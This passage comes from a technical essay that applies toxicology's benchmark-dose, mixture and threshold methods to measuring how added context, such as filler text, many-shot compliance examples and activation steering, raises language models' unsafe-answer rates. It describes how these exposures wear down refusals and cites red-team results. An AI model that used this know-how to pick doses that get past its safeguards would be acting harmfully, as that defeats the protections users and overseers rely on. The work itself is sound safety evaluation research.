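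More and colleagues warn that ignoring clusters makes the interval too narrow. For yes/no data, they recommend the beta-binomial distribution, which lets the underlying rate vary between clusters, with ρ estimated from the data. The Rao–Scott transformation, now part of the EPA's software, is simpler. It divides both the count and the total by the design effect, so with a design effect of 3, 24 unsafe answers out of 200 become 8 out of 67.

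Neither remedy fully covers a test that sends the same requests at every dose, because the results at different doses are then related too, like measurements of one patient before and after treatment. The bootstrap handles both kinds of dependence. The tester draws requests at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and keeps all of each request's answers at every dose. The tester repeats this to make a few thousand sets and refits the curve to each one to get a benchmark dose. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these benchmark doses serve as the BMDL and BMDU. If the requests come in groups, such as 20 versions of one question, the tester should draw whole groups.

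For a fixed number of answers, using more requests with fewer repeats of each gives a more precise average curve. Repeats are still needed to find out how individual requests behave.

### Requests that differ in susceptibility

A curve averaged over many requests can have a shape that no single request follows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case, though with repeated attempts instead of added context. It uses data from earlier studies, one in which models made many attempts at 128 mathematics problems and another in which testers made many attempts to get harmful answers to 159 requests.

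If one attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. The data for single requests followed that pattern, but the negative logarithm of the average success rate across requests fell much more slowly, as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law depends on having enough requests with a very small p. These requests keep failing long after the others have succeeded, so they dominate the average when k is large. With Llama 3 8B, every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no such group, and the average did not follow a power law.

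Differences in susceptibility between requests could also produce the curve in the worked example. Suppose that each request's extra risk at dose d follows an exponential curve, 1 − exp(−λd), where λ is the request's susceptibility. If λ is exponentially distributed across requests with a mean of 1/256, the average extra risk is exactly d / (d + 256), which is a log-logistic curve.

In that case, the benchmark dose of 28,400 tokens would describe the set as a whole but would be far off for most individual requests. The most susceptible tenth of requests would have benchmark doses below about 12,000 tokens, the median would be 39,000, and the least susceptible tenth would be above 256,000. Extrapolating the average curve to 2.56 million tokens would also be misleading. On that curve, the model still handles 9% of the initially safe requests safely, but the median request would have only a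 0.1% chance of a safe answer.

Other mixtures could give the same average. Repeated answers help to tell them apart, but a tester who samples 20 answers to a request can't distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.01%. Schaeffer and colleagues dealt with this by fitting one distribution to the success rates of all the requests, instead of estimating each rate separately. On artificial data with a known exponent, this estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual method. A tester could do the same for λ, and report the benchmark dose for a susceptible request, say at the 10th percentile, next to the one for the average.

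### Requests removed in advance

Some testers, including Kim and colleagues, keep only the requests that the model refuses when no text is added. This makes the background rate look lower than it is.

If 50 of 200 requests each have a 20% chance of an unsafe answer with no added text, and the other 150 have none, the true background rate is 5%. One round of screening removes about 10 of the 50, and the tester records a background rate of zero for the remaining 190. But 40 of those still have a 20% chance of an unsafe answer, so a second run with no added text would produce about eight unsafe answers, or 4.2%. Filler with no effect would therefore appear to raise the rate from zero to 4.2%.

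The benchmark dose then comes out too low, because the tester looks for the dose at which the rate reaches 10% when the correct target for the remaining requests is 13.8%. Screening can also push the benchmark dose up, because it removes some of the requests likely to fail first, and the remaining set may look more resistant than the original. Which effect is larger depends on the requests.

Keeping every request is better. If the tester has a good reason to screen requests, the zero-dose group needs new answers that weren't used in the screening, and the result applies only to the kind of request that passed. Similarly, the EPA advises analysts to fix a curve's background at zero only when the effect clearly can't occur without exposure.

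### When the response falls

All five standard curves rise steadily or stay flat, as benchmark-dose modelling assumes, but some of the curves measured for language models rise, fall and rise again. Fitting a standard curve to such data still gives a benchmark dose, but the result is often meaningless.

The tester should first check whether the fall is real. With 200 requests per dose, a drop from 12% to 9% could easily be chance. Testing a few extra doses around the one where the rate starts to fall, with new filler and more requests, would help the tester decide.

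A real fall may mean that something else is interfering with the response. More and colleagues describe a cancer study of lasiocarpine, a plant toxin, in which rats on the highest dose had fewer tumours than those on lower doses, presumably because they didn't live long enough to develop them. All the females in that group had died by week 69. A model's rate of harmful answers can likewise fall because the model has lost ability. If the matched benign tasks show this, the tester can switch to measuring a response that separates unwillingness from inability.

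Another option is to fit the curve only to the doses below the fall. More and colleagues accept leaving out a high dose if another effect has clearly distorted it. The EPA allows it when no curve fits, provided that the analyst justifies the choice, reports the results with and without that dose, and limits the conclusions to the remaining range. In the EPA's example, the share of animals with tumours rose from zero to 70% over four doses and then levelled off at 75%. With all five doses, the curve fitted badly (p = 0.006) and gave a benchmark dose of 59. Without the highest dose, it fitted well (p = 0.54) and the benchmark dose rose to 70.

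A restricted range is harder to justify for language models, because someone trying to defeat a safeguard can choose the dose. If the unsafe rate peaks at 1,000 tokens, falls, and rises again near 128,000, both the peak and the later rise matter. A flexible curve, such as a spline made of short polynomial pieces, can fit the whole pattern. The tester can then report every dose at which the curve crosses the BMR, starting with the lowest. Flexible curves need many more doses, because with only five they may just fit the noise.

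If the curve falls before it rises, the benchmark dose can come long after the unsafe rate has started to climb. Suppose the rate is 20% with no added text, 5% at 8,000 tokens and 30% at 128,000. An extra risk of 10% over background means a rate of 28%, so the benchmark dose would be close to 128,000 tokens, by which point the rate has risen more than 20 points from its lowest level. For a product that always has several thousand tokens of instructions and documents in its context, the rate at that length is a more useful baseline than the rate at zero.

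Sometimes the tester should report no benchmark dose. In their Bayesian study, Fang and colleagues marked flat or falling data as failures and did not estimate a dose from them, and they note that the EPA's software does the same. The tester can still publish the rate at each dose with its confidence interval. If the rate never reached the BMR, the tester should report that no benchmark dose was found up to the highest dose tested (for example, 128,000 tokens), not that length has no effect on the model.

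### What to report

Both the EPA and More and colleagues ask for enough detail for someone else to repeat the analysis. That means the counts and totals at every dose, the BMR and the reason for it, every fitted curve with its constants and measures of fit, the method used to calculate the confidence limits, the software version, and a plot of the curve with the data.

A report of a language model test also needs to include the exact model version and sampling settings, the source and position of the filler, the number of requests and the number of answers, any screening, and the judge's error rates. The requests may be too dangerous to publish, but the tester can describe their topics and report how much the unsafe rate varies between requests.

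More and colleagues recommend reporting results to two significant figures. For the worked example, the headline result would be a benchmark dose of 28,000 tokens of unrelated filler for 10% extra risk, with limits of 20,000 and 40,000 tokens if the 200 requests are independent and the background risk is estimated as part of the curve fit. The result includes the kind of text because each kind has its own curve.

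## Predicting the effect of several exposures together

Most real contexts mix several kinds of added text, and testing every mixture is rarely practical. Four exposures at five doses each make 625 combinations.

Toxicologists have the same problem with chemicals. They measure the effect of each chemical alone, then calculate what a mixture would do if its ingredients did not affect one another. They call an effect larger than the prediction synergy, and a smaller one antagonism. But they can reasonably calculate the prediction in more than one way, so the same result can count as synergy under one method and antagonism under another.

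### Concentration addition

Loewe (1927), in *Die Mischarznei*, explained the older prediction with two pills that contain the same drug, one coated red and the other green. A patient who takes half an effective dose in red pills and half in green has taken one effective dose. Concentration addition, or dose addition, treats every exposure as a stronger or weaker version of the same drug. A mixture then produces the chosen effect when

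d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ + … = 1

For each exposure, d is its dose in the mixture and D is the dose that would produce the effect alone. If the effect is 10% extra risk, each D is a benchmark dose. Suppose either 28,000 tokens of filler or 24 compliance examples would produce that effect alone. Then 14,000 tokens with 12 examples should also produce it, as should 21,000 tokens with 6 examples.

Loewe plotted the dose of one drug against the dose of the other and drew a line through the mixtures that had equal effects. Concentration addition gives a straight line. Under synergy the line bends towards zero, because smaller doses are enough, and under antagonism it bends away. Some of the data came from Loewe and Muischnek's *Über Kombinationswirkungen* (1926). Mixtures of the sleeping drug Veronal with various painkillers were less deadly to animals than predicted. The heart drugs digitalis and strophanthus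 were deadlier together than predicted, although Loewe had expected simple addition because they act so similarly.

Loewe also found that one mixture could behave differently for different effects, and concluded that each effect needs its own study. The same caution applies to language models, because two exposures might have an additive effect on refusals but not on completed harm.

The formula doesn't work for an exposure that never reaches the chosen effect alone, because that exposure has no D. This happens if its curve levels off below 10%, or if the text makes the model safer, as harmless examples did in the defence that Zhang and colleagues tested. Toxicologists have partial solutions. For two chemicals with different maximum effects, slides by the EPA researcher Broughton (2025) give the usual formula for effects up to 70% of the lower maximum and a modified one above that. If one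 chemical has no effect alone, it may be enough to measure the other's curve with and without it, according to *Background Information on the Assessment of Additivity and Interactions*, an appendix to guidance from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR).

### Independent action

Bliss (1939), in *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly*, distinguished poisons that can replace each other from poisons that act in separate ways. For the separate kind, an animal survives only if it survives each poison, so the survival probabilities multiply:

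extra risk of the mixture = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) …

Each P is the extra risk from one exposure alone, at its dose in the mixture. ATSDR gives an example in which one chemical harms 8% of animals and another harms 17%. If susceptibilities to the two chemicals are unrelated, the mixture harms 23.6%. If the animals most sensitive to one chemical are also the most sensitive to the other, it harms 17%, because the 8% are all among the 17%. If the animals most sensitive to one are the least sensitive to the other, it harms 25%.

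Harmful requests probably resemble the animals with matching sensitivities, since any kind of text may easily push the model into answering a request that it is already close to answering. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests each have a 50% chance of an unsafe answer under either exposure alone, and the other 80 have no chance. Each exposure then has an average extra risk of 10%, so independent action predicts 19% for the two together. Applying independent action to each request separately gives a 75% chance for each of the 20, or 15% overall. A tester who used only the averages would mistake a result of 15% for antagonism.

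Toxicologists can rarely check this directly, because they can't give a second poison to an animal that the first has killed. But a tester can send a model the same request under each exposure as many times as necessary, estimate the request's two probabilities, and average the predictions across requests.

Both concentration addition and independent action normally predict that two harmful exposures will have a larger effect together than either has alone, so a larger combined effect is not evidence of synergy. For example, Anil and colleagues found that combining many-shot prompts with one other exposure had a stronger effect at every length tested, while combining them with another gave mixed results. A tester would also need the dose-response curve of each part to call the stronger combination synergistic.

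### Half a benchmark dose of each

Suppose a context contains half the benchmark dose of each of two exposures. Concentration addition predicts an extra risk of 10%, whatever the shape of the dose-response curves, because the two halves add up to one full benchmark dose. Under independent action, the predicted risk depends on how steep the curves are.

On a log-logistic curve with slope b, halving the dose divides the odds of the extra risk by 2^b. At the benchmark dose the odds are 1 to 9.

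- If both slopes are 1, half the dose gives odds of 1 to 18, or an extra risk of 5.3%. Independent action predicts 1 − (18/19)², or about 10.2%.
- If both slopes are 3, half the dose gives odds of 1 to 72, or an extra risk of 1.4%. Independent action predicts 1 − (72/73)², or about 2.7%.

A measured extra risk of 10% would therefore agree with both predictions if the slopes were 1. If the slopes were 3, it would still agree with concentration addition but would be almost four times what independent action predicts. We therefore need to know the slopes before claiming synergy from such a result.

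Loewe's pills show that independent action can badly underestimate a combined effect. Suppose a tester divides one benchmark dose of filler into two equal parts, A and B. Together they produce 10% extra risk by definition, but with a slope of 3, independent action predicts 2.7%. The tester would wrongly conclude that A and B are synergistic, even though they are the same filler.

Regulators mostly start from concentration addition. The EPA (2024) framework for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, describes it as the agency's default. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk*, recommend it to the European Food Safety Authority because it usually predicts more harm than independent action does and needs only one reference dose for each chemical. Independent action needs each chemical's effect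 at its exact dose in the mixture. They report that the two methods usually predict a given effect at doses that differ by a factor of five or less.

Concentration addition may not be the more cautious choice for language models. If both slopes are 0.5, independent action predicts an extra risk of 14%, which is higher than concentration addition predicts. Shallow curves are plausible for added text, since some models lose most of their safety with the first document and little with later ones. A cautious tester should calculate both predictions and use the higher one.

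### Adding up log-odds

Bigelow and colleagues offer a third prediction, from an experiment that combined examples with activation steering. Steering adds a vector, a list of numbers that represents some trait, to a model's internal activity as it processes text. In their theory, examples supply evidence for a persona and steering changes how likely the model considered that persona at the start. In log-odds the two effects simply add:

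log odds of the behaviour = b + a m + γ N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. With no steering, this is their sigmoid for examples alone. Steering shifts that curve, so the number of examples needed to reach 50% becomes

N* = (−(b + a m)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the earlier invented case (b = −6, γ = 0.75, α = 0.5, N* = 64), steering that adds 1.5 to the log-odds lowers N* to 36, and steering that subtracts 1.5 raises it to 100.

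The researchers tested 33 steering strengths with 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and drew 100 random sets of examples for each combination. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and measured values of N* had a correlation of 0.97 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, though that model needed far fewer examples.

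The rule didn't hold for very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards 50%, the chance level on a yes/no question. Steering had no clear effect in some models, including Phi-4-mini. The questions asked about personality and attitudes, so the experiment doesn't show that refusals follow the same rule. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a modest interaction, because a formula can be slightly wrong about how two strong effects combine and still predict most of the variation. A more direct test would add a term for the product of the two effects and check whether it improved the predictions.

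The effects of two kinds of text might also add up in log-odds, although this experiment did not test that. The table compares the three predictions for half a benchmark dose of each exposure, with a background rate of 1%.

| Slope of both curves | Concentration addition | Independent action | Log-odds addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 14% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 10.2% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 5.3% | 12% |
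| 3 | 10% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

The log-odds predictions are high because the background rate is low. With slopes of 1, half a benchmark dose multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by about 6.6. Two such exposures multiply the odds by 43, which raises the rate from 1% to about 30%. If the background rate were 10%, the predicted extra risk would be only 12%.

With slopes of 1 and a background of 1%, a measured extra risk of 20% would be twice what the two toxicological methods predict but well below the log-odds prediction. This difference matters because many researchers test for interactions with logistic regression. Its interaction term shows whether the data depart from log-odds addition, so it doesn't test either toxicological prediction.

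### An experiment that can detect an interaction

ATSDR recommends measuring each ingredient's dose-response curve, choosing a no-interaction model, using it to predict the mixture's effect, and comparing that prediction statistically with the observed effect. Here is one way to do this for filler and compliance examples, assuming a pilot study put the benchmark doses at 28,000 tokens of filler and 24 compliance examples.

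| Arm | Filler, in tokens | Compliance examples |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 0 |
| Filler alone | 7,000, 14,000, 28,000 and 56,000 | 0 |
| Examples alone | 0 | 6, 12, 24 and 48 |
| Fixed-ratio mixture | 3,500, 7,000, 14,000 and 28,000 | 3, 6, 12 and 24 |
| Extra combinations | 14,000 or 28,000 | 24 with the smaller amount, 12 with the larger |

That makes 15 conditions, each with 200 requests, for a total of 3,000 answers. The tester estimates the slopes from the single-exposure arms. The mixture arm keeps the two exposures in a constant ratio, as Bliss advised, so the tester can fit one curve to it and calculate a benchmark dose for the mixture. The extra combinations complete a three-by-three factorial design, in which every level of one exposure (none, half or all of its benchmark dose) occurs with every level of the other.

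Suppose the mixture reaches 10% extra risk at 7,000 tokens with 6 examples. Each amount is a quarter of its benchmark dose, so the fractions sum to 0.5 and the mixture is twice as potent as concentration addition predicts. Bootstrapping all three curves together gives a confidence interval for this sum. An interval entirely below 1 is evidence of synergy relative to concentration addition, and one entirely above 1 is evidence of antagonism.

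Testing a combination at one ratio may not be enough to show whether a prediction holds at other ratios. In Bliss's analysis of two insecticides tested on house flies, a mixture with nearly four parts of pyrethrin to one of rotenone, measured in equally toxic units, was about as deadly as expected, but a mixture with roughly equal parts was significantly deadlier than expected.

The number of requests needed to tell the two predictions apart depends on how much they differ. With slopes of 3 and a background of 1%, half a benchmark dose of each exposure should give about 22 unsafe answers in 200 under concentration addition and about 7 under independent action, a clear difference. With slopes of 1, telling 10% from 10.2% would take more than 100,000 answers, which would hardly be worth the effort because either prediction would be adequate.

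Large interactions seem uncommon among chemicals. ATSDR describes a study of 350 pairs of industrial chemicals in which the predicted lethal dose was between 0.23 and 5.09 times the measured one. In a review cited in More and colleagues' mixtures guidance, synergy occurred in 7% of 194 pesticide mixtures, and 95% of the synergistic mixtures involved one of two chemical classes. Nobody has comparable figures for text, but there is reason to expect larger interactions, because an instruction can change what a model does with everything else it reads, as the role instruction did in the filler tests by Kim and colleagues.

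*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) measured an interaction of this kind with a two-by-two design. The context contained either harmful or safe text, paired with either a neutral instruction or an instruction to imitate the text. The response was the share of answers to other questions that showed misaligned behaviour. With harmful text about finance, the share was zero under the neutral instruction and 66.4% under the instruction to imitate. With safe text, it was zero under both. The interaction is the instruction's effect with harmful text minus its effect with safe text, which here is 66.4 percentage points. It was 52.3 points for text about sports and 32.0 for text about false beliefs.

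Since neither exposure did much alone, concentration addition and independent action would both predict almost no effect from the pair. Log-odds addition could still fit the result. If the true rate were one in a million with neither exposure and one in 1,000 with either alone, log-odds addition would predict 50% with both. A small test would show the three lower rates as zero. The study also notes that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern, and that its safe texts were only about half as long as the harmful ones.

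Other factorial tests have found small interactions. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated two parts of each prompt, separately and together, and tested eight interactions affecting how often Gemini and DeepSeek models refused. One was significant after correction for the number of tests. When both parts were in Spanish, DeepSeek's refusal rate was 4.7 points higher than if the two effects had simply added up. The corresponding interaction for unsafe answers was not significant.

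*LongGuard* varied the length and topic of its filler and the position of the unsafe passage. At all eight lengths, classifiers detected more unsafe samples when the filler was on the same topic as the passage, by 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points, so the effects of topic and length were roughly additive. Position interacted with length and mattered much more in long inputs than in short ones, which would not have been visible in an experiment at one length.

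### Order and limited space

Even for drugs, timing can change how a mixture works. Loewe found that the joint effect of the two heart drugs depended on how fast they flowed into the vein. Bromide and a sleeping drug had their greatest joint effect when a suitable interval separated the doses.

None of the three formulas accounts for order, so each predicts the same unsafe rate whether the examples come before or after the filler. If swapping them changes the rate, a single prediction can't be right for both orders. Such differences are likely, since position mattered even for filler alone in the tests by Hadeliya and colleagues. The number of possible orders rises from two with two exposures to 24 with four. For two exposures, a tester could run both orders at one or two mixture doses and, if the results differ, fit a separate curve for each.

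Swapping two texts also changes how far each one is from the request. If 28,000 tokens of filler move from before the examples to after them, the examples are 28,000 tokens further from the request. To find out whether distance explains the change in behaviour, the tester can replace the filler with neutral text just long enough to keep the distance and test the examples in both positions, or compare several kinds of filler of equal length.

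All the texts in a context window share a fixed number of tokens, so a larger dose of one leaves less room for the others. Chemical mixtures have no equivalent limit. With a window of 128,000 tokens and examples of 300 tokens each, 100,000 tokens of filler leave room for at most 93 examples, and fewer once the instructions and the request are included. A factorial design that pairs the highest doses of both exposures may therefore be impossible to run. The tester can lower the top doses or leave out the combinations that don't fit, but shouldn't shorten the texts to make them fit, because that changes the doses.

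The limit also makes it necessary to distinguish adding text from replacing it. A user who adds a report to a conversation that already contains 24 examples makes the context longer without changing the number of examples. A product that always fills its context window has to remove some of one text to make room for another. An experiment on replacement might keep the total length at 32,000 tokens while swapping filler for examples. If the unsafe rate doesn't change, the examples may have had no effect, or their effect may have cancelled out the benefit of removing filler. Telling these apart requires the dose-response curve for filler alone.

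Adding 24 examples also lengthens the context by 7,200 tokens. The dose-response curve for examples already includes any effect of that length, so a tester who also included those tokens in the filler dose would count them twice when predicting the effect of the mixture.

Some products drop or summarise older text when the context window fills up. A mixture could then push out the developer's safety instructions even if neither exposure would do so alone. The resulting rise in unsafe answers would look like synergy between the two texts, when the cause was the missing instructions. The tester should record what the model received in every run and analyse runs with missing text separately.

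## Testing for a threshold, setting a limit and comparing models

A company that has measured dose-response curves for its model may want to use them to set a simple rule, such as a maximum length for uploaded documents. The most natural limit would be a threshold, a dose below which added text has no effect. But finding no effect at some dose is weak evidence of a threshold, because a test can miss an effect if either the effect or the test is very small.

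### Three reasons for seeing no effect

Suppose a tester finds no clear rise in unsafe answers at 16,000 tokens. There may be a true threshold at a higher dose. The curve may be steep, with a real but tiny effect at 16,000 tokens. Or the effect may be large and the test too small to detect it.

A steep curve is almost impossible to tell from a threshold. For example, if a log-logistic curve has a slope of 6 and a benchmark dose of 32,000 tokens for 10% extra risk, the extra risk at 16,000 tokens is only 0.17%. With a background rate of 1%, the tester would need more than 50,000 requests at each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. For many practical purposes, it wouldn't matter whether the curve was steep or had a threshold, since 16,000 tokens would add almost no risk in either case.

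An undetected effect matters much more if the slope is 1 instead of 6, because the extra risk at 16,000 tokens is then 5.3%. A test with 50 requests at that dose would produce about three unsafe answers, compared with none or one at zero dose, and that difference is too small to be statistically significant.

In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, models failed a basic safety requirement in 6 of 72 cases with an added policy and in 1 of 72 without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.12), but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a serious one. *PresenceBench* treats the result only as a hypothesis to test further.

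### Why smaller studies give laxer limits

A limit set at the NOAEL, the highest tested dose with no statistically detectable effect, depends on this uncertainty. In the worked data set, 2 of 200 requests got unsafe answers with no added text, and 8 of 200 did with 8,000 tokens of it. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, so 8,000 tokens counts as having no detectable effect. A tester with only 50 requests per dose would expect roughly the counts in the last column.

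| | 200 requests per dose | 50 requests per dose |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe at zero dose | 2 | 1 |
| Unsafe at 8,000 tokens | 8 (p ≈ 0.10) | 2 |
| Unsafe at 32,000 tokens | 24 (p < 0.001) | 6 (p ≈ 0.11) |
| NOAEL | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Extra risk there on the fitted curve | 3% | 11% |

The smaller study gives a limit four times as high for the same model, so a company that wanted a generous limit could get one by testing less. By contrast, testing less lowers the BMDL, the lower confidence limit of the benchmark dose. With a quarter of the requests, the standard error of the benchmark dose doubles, and the BMDL falls from about 21,000 tokens to about 16,000 (with the background rate held at 1%).

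The EPA lists several other faults with the NOAEL. It has to be one of the doses tested, so it depends on which doses the tester chose. It doesn't reflect the shape of the curve, and there is no NOAEL if even the lowest dose has a detectable effect. It also corresponds to a different level of harm in each study, which makes it a poor basis for comparisons. The effect at a NOAEL averaged about 5–20% in the studies the EPA cites, and according to More and colleagues it is close to 10% for yes/no data.

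The EPA still accepts a NOAEL when the data can't support a curve, as long as the analyst acknowledges the NOAEL's limits. A tester who reports a NOAEL for this reason should also publish the confidence interval for the effect at that level. For the smaller study in the table, the interval at 32,000 tokens extends to a rise of about 22 percentage points, which most readers would consider an effect.

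### When there are no failures at all

A model may give no unsafe answers at some dose. If the true rate is p and the requests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The upper end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 50 requests, this gives the EPA's figure of 7%. For 200, it gives 1.8%.

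*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a one-sided limit, which replaces 0.025 with 0.05 and is roughly 3/n when n requests produce no failures. With no failures in 520 requests, the upper limit is 0.57%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes almost 3,000 requests, more than in any test set the paper reviewed. On the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT test, a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 73% chance of a perfect score.

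Both formulas assume independent requests. If a tester collects 200 answers by asking 40 requests five times each, and the design effect is 3 as in the earlier example, those answers are worth about 67 independent ones, and the two-sided upper limit rises from 1.8% to 5.4%. At a dose with no failures, every answer has the same score, so the tester has to estimate the design effect from other doses or an earlier study.

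Published results of zero are often hard to put into such a formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's was based on counting tasks that a model could attempt 30 times each, so the two numbers measure different things. Neither is a simple count of independent trials. If a developer reports "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule, readers can't be sure that there were no failures.

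### Fitting a model with a threshold

A tester can look for a threshold more directly by fitting a curve that has one. A common form keeps the unsafe rate at its background level, g, up to a threshold dose c:

P(d) = g, if d ≤ c

P(d) = g + (1 − g)(1 − exp(−m(d − c))), if d > c

Here m sets how fast the rate rises after the threshold. The tester fits this curve and a smooth one to the same counts and compares them by AIC. The threshold model becomes a smooth curve when c is zero, so the tester can also use a likelihood-ratio test. Its statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the threshold, and a value above about 3.84 usually counts as significant at the 5% level. *A non-parametric framework for estimating threshold limit values* reports a statistic of 7.3 in favour of a threshold in data on dust exposure in Munich.

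In the worked data set, the best-fitting threshold is zero, so the statistic is also zero. A threshold could still exist, because the 95% confidence interval includes every value up to about 7,000 tokens. *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* makes the same point about studies of people, where a fitted curve may show no sign of a threshold even though one lies within its margin of error.

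The opposite mistake, finding a threshold that doesn't exist, can be very common. Krull (2020), in *Comparing statistical analyses to estimate thresholds in ecotoxicology*, tested several methods on 36,000 artificial data sets, half generated from curves with a threshold and half from smooth curves. Each data set imitated a survival test on 180 organisms. One method, piecewise regression, joins a flat line to a sloping one. For steep curves tested at 15 concentrations and a control, it favoured a threshold in 92.7% of the data sets that had one and in 92.1% of those that didn't, so a positive result was almost no evidence of a threshold. Two other methods rarely gave strong support for a threshold even when there was one.

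Krull also found that the dose producing a 5% effect on a smooth curve usually estimated the threshold more accurately than threshold models did, except when the curve was steep and had a true threshold. This supports the EPA's advice to leave threshold terms out of benchmark-dose models in most cases. A tester who has good reason to suspect a threshold should add doses around it. Generating artificial data from the best-fitting smooth curve also helps, because the tester can then count how often the method falsely detects a threshold.

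### Sharp thresholds behind a gradual curve

The average curve across many requests can be gradual even if each request has a sharp threshold, as with the switching points for compliance examples. If 1% of the initially safe requests have thresholds under 2,600 tokens, 10% under 28,400 and half under 256,000, the average can be exactly the smooth curve from the worked example.

Researchers can distinguish sharp thresholds from a gradual rise in each request's risk by repeating each request. At 28,400 tokens, if the thresholds are sharp, the model would always fail on 10% of the initially safe requests and never fail on the rest. If each request's risk instead rises gradually, with the exponential spread of susceptibilities described earlier, the model would fail more than half the time on only about 0.2% of requests at that length. Twenty answers to each request would easily be enough to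 distinguish the two cases.

The threshold for a set of requests can be no higher than the lowest threshold of any request in it, so adding a single sensitive request can lower the set's threshold. If the model already answers a request unsafely with no added text, that request's threshold is effectively zero.

### Can experiments show a threshold?

Toxicologists have argued for decades about whether thresholds exist. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* (White, Cote and colleagues, 2008) describes a meeting of 17 experts, most of whom favoured assuming no threshold for a whole population unless the evidence shows otherwise. Large studies of people exposed to lead, ozone, fine particles and second-hand smoke had generally not found one. White and colleagues accept that individuals may have thresholds, but argue that differences between people smooth them out across the population. If a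 chemical adds to a process that is already making some people ill, others are probably close to illness, and a very small dose could affect them.

Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, reject this as a general rule. Living things constantly correct small disturbances, so a small enough dose may leave the body's working state unchanged. They argue that differences between people broaden the curve but don't make it straight near zero. They also suggest that errors in measuring exposure hide thresholds in studies of people. In simulations they cite, everyone had the same sharp threshold, but realistic errors in estimating each person's exposure to air pollution made the curve look straight.

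Experiments alone can't settle whether a threshold exists. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data* states that no experiment can prove the absence of an effect. A rise at one low dose also doesn't exclude a threshold at a lower dose. The choice between assuming a threshold and assuming none therefore depends partly on what scientists know about how the harm occurs.

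The argument against a threshold seems stronger for language models if some requests already fail with no added text, because others are then probably close to failing. Models also have no known equivalent of the body's self-correction. Added tokens generally change the calculation that produces the next token, though the change may be tiny or may make the answer safer. The objection about measurement error is weaker here, because a tester knows exactly how many tokens each run contained. However, the added text still varies in its relevance to the request, which could blur a threshold in a similar way.

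A limit doesn't need a threshold, however. *Regulation of chemicals demands assessment of risks rather than identification of hazards* argues that most harmful effects have thresholds, but notes that regulators can still set limits for the others based on the likelihood of harm. For a model, that means choosing a small extra risk to accept and finding the dose that produces it.

### From a benchmark dose to a limit

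Regulators start from the BMDL and divide it by uncertainty factors:

limit = BMDL / (U₁ × U₂ × …)

More and colleagues apply the same factors whether they start from a BMDL or a NOAEL. The BMDL already covers chance variation in the study, so the factors account for differences that the study didn't examine. These include differences between species, but a test of a language model leaves other differences unexamined.

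| Gap | Why the limit might be too high | How to measure the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Untested topics | The model may fail sooner on other kinds of harmful request | Estimate a benchmark dose for each of many topics |
| Untested languages | Safety training may hold up less well in some languages | Translate the requests and repeat the main doses |
| Model updates | A new version may have a different curve | Compare benchmark doses across several past versions |

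If each of the three gaps is given an invented factor of 2, the factors multiply to 8, and dividing the worked example's BMDL of 20,000 tokens by 8 gives a limit of 2,500 tokens. These factors have no empirical basis yet. A tester could derive a factor from data by measuring benchmark doses for 30 topics and dividing the overall benchmark dose by that of one of the most sensitive topics. The result might not apply to other models. Hadeliya and colleagues warn that safety measures for long contexts may not generalise easily between models, because the models they tested behaved so differently.

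The protection that the same factor gives also depends heavily on the slope of the curve. Dividing the benchmark dose by 8 reduces the extra risk from 10% to 1.4% if the slope is 1, and to 0.02% if the slope is 3. A tester should therefore report both the limit and the estimated risk at that limit. White and colleagues describe a proposal to add another factor for severe effects, which would make sense for requests where one unsafe answer could do great harm.

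A 2,500-token limit would be useless for a product that summarises long reports. The company could try to shift the dose-response curve, for example by checking documents in pieces or repeating the safety rules, and measure the benchmark dose again with that safeguard.

### Margin of exposure

Where regulators don't have enough data to set a limit, or think any exposure is undesirable, they often use the margin of exposure:

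margin of exposure = BMDL / actual exposure

With a BMDL of 20,000 tokens, a user who adds 1,000 tokens has a margin of 20, and one who adds 40,000 has a margin of 0.5. A margin below 1 means the exposure is above the BMDL. The margin seems a better starting point for language models than a fixed limit, because using it doesn't require claiming that any length is safe. Nobody has established how large a margin needs to be, so for now it is most useful for deciding which products or groups of users need attention first.

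If the company knows how long its users' contexts are, it can also estimate the number of failures. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests arrive with 1,000 added tokens and 10% with 64,000. On the simplified curve from the worked example, the extra risks are 0.4% and 20%, which average about 2.4% across all the requests. The long contexts account for about 85% of the extra failures, so a margin calculated for the typical user would not reflect most of the extra risk.

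### When someone chooses the dose

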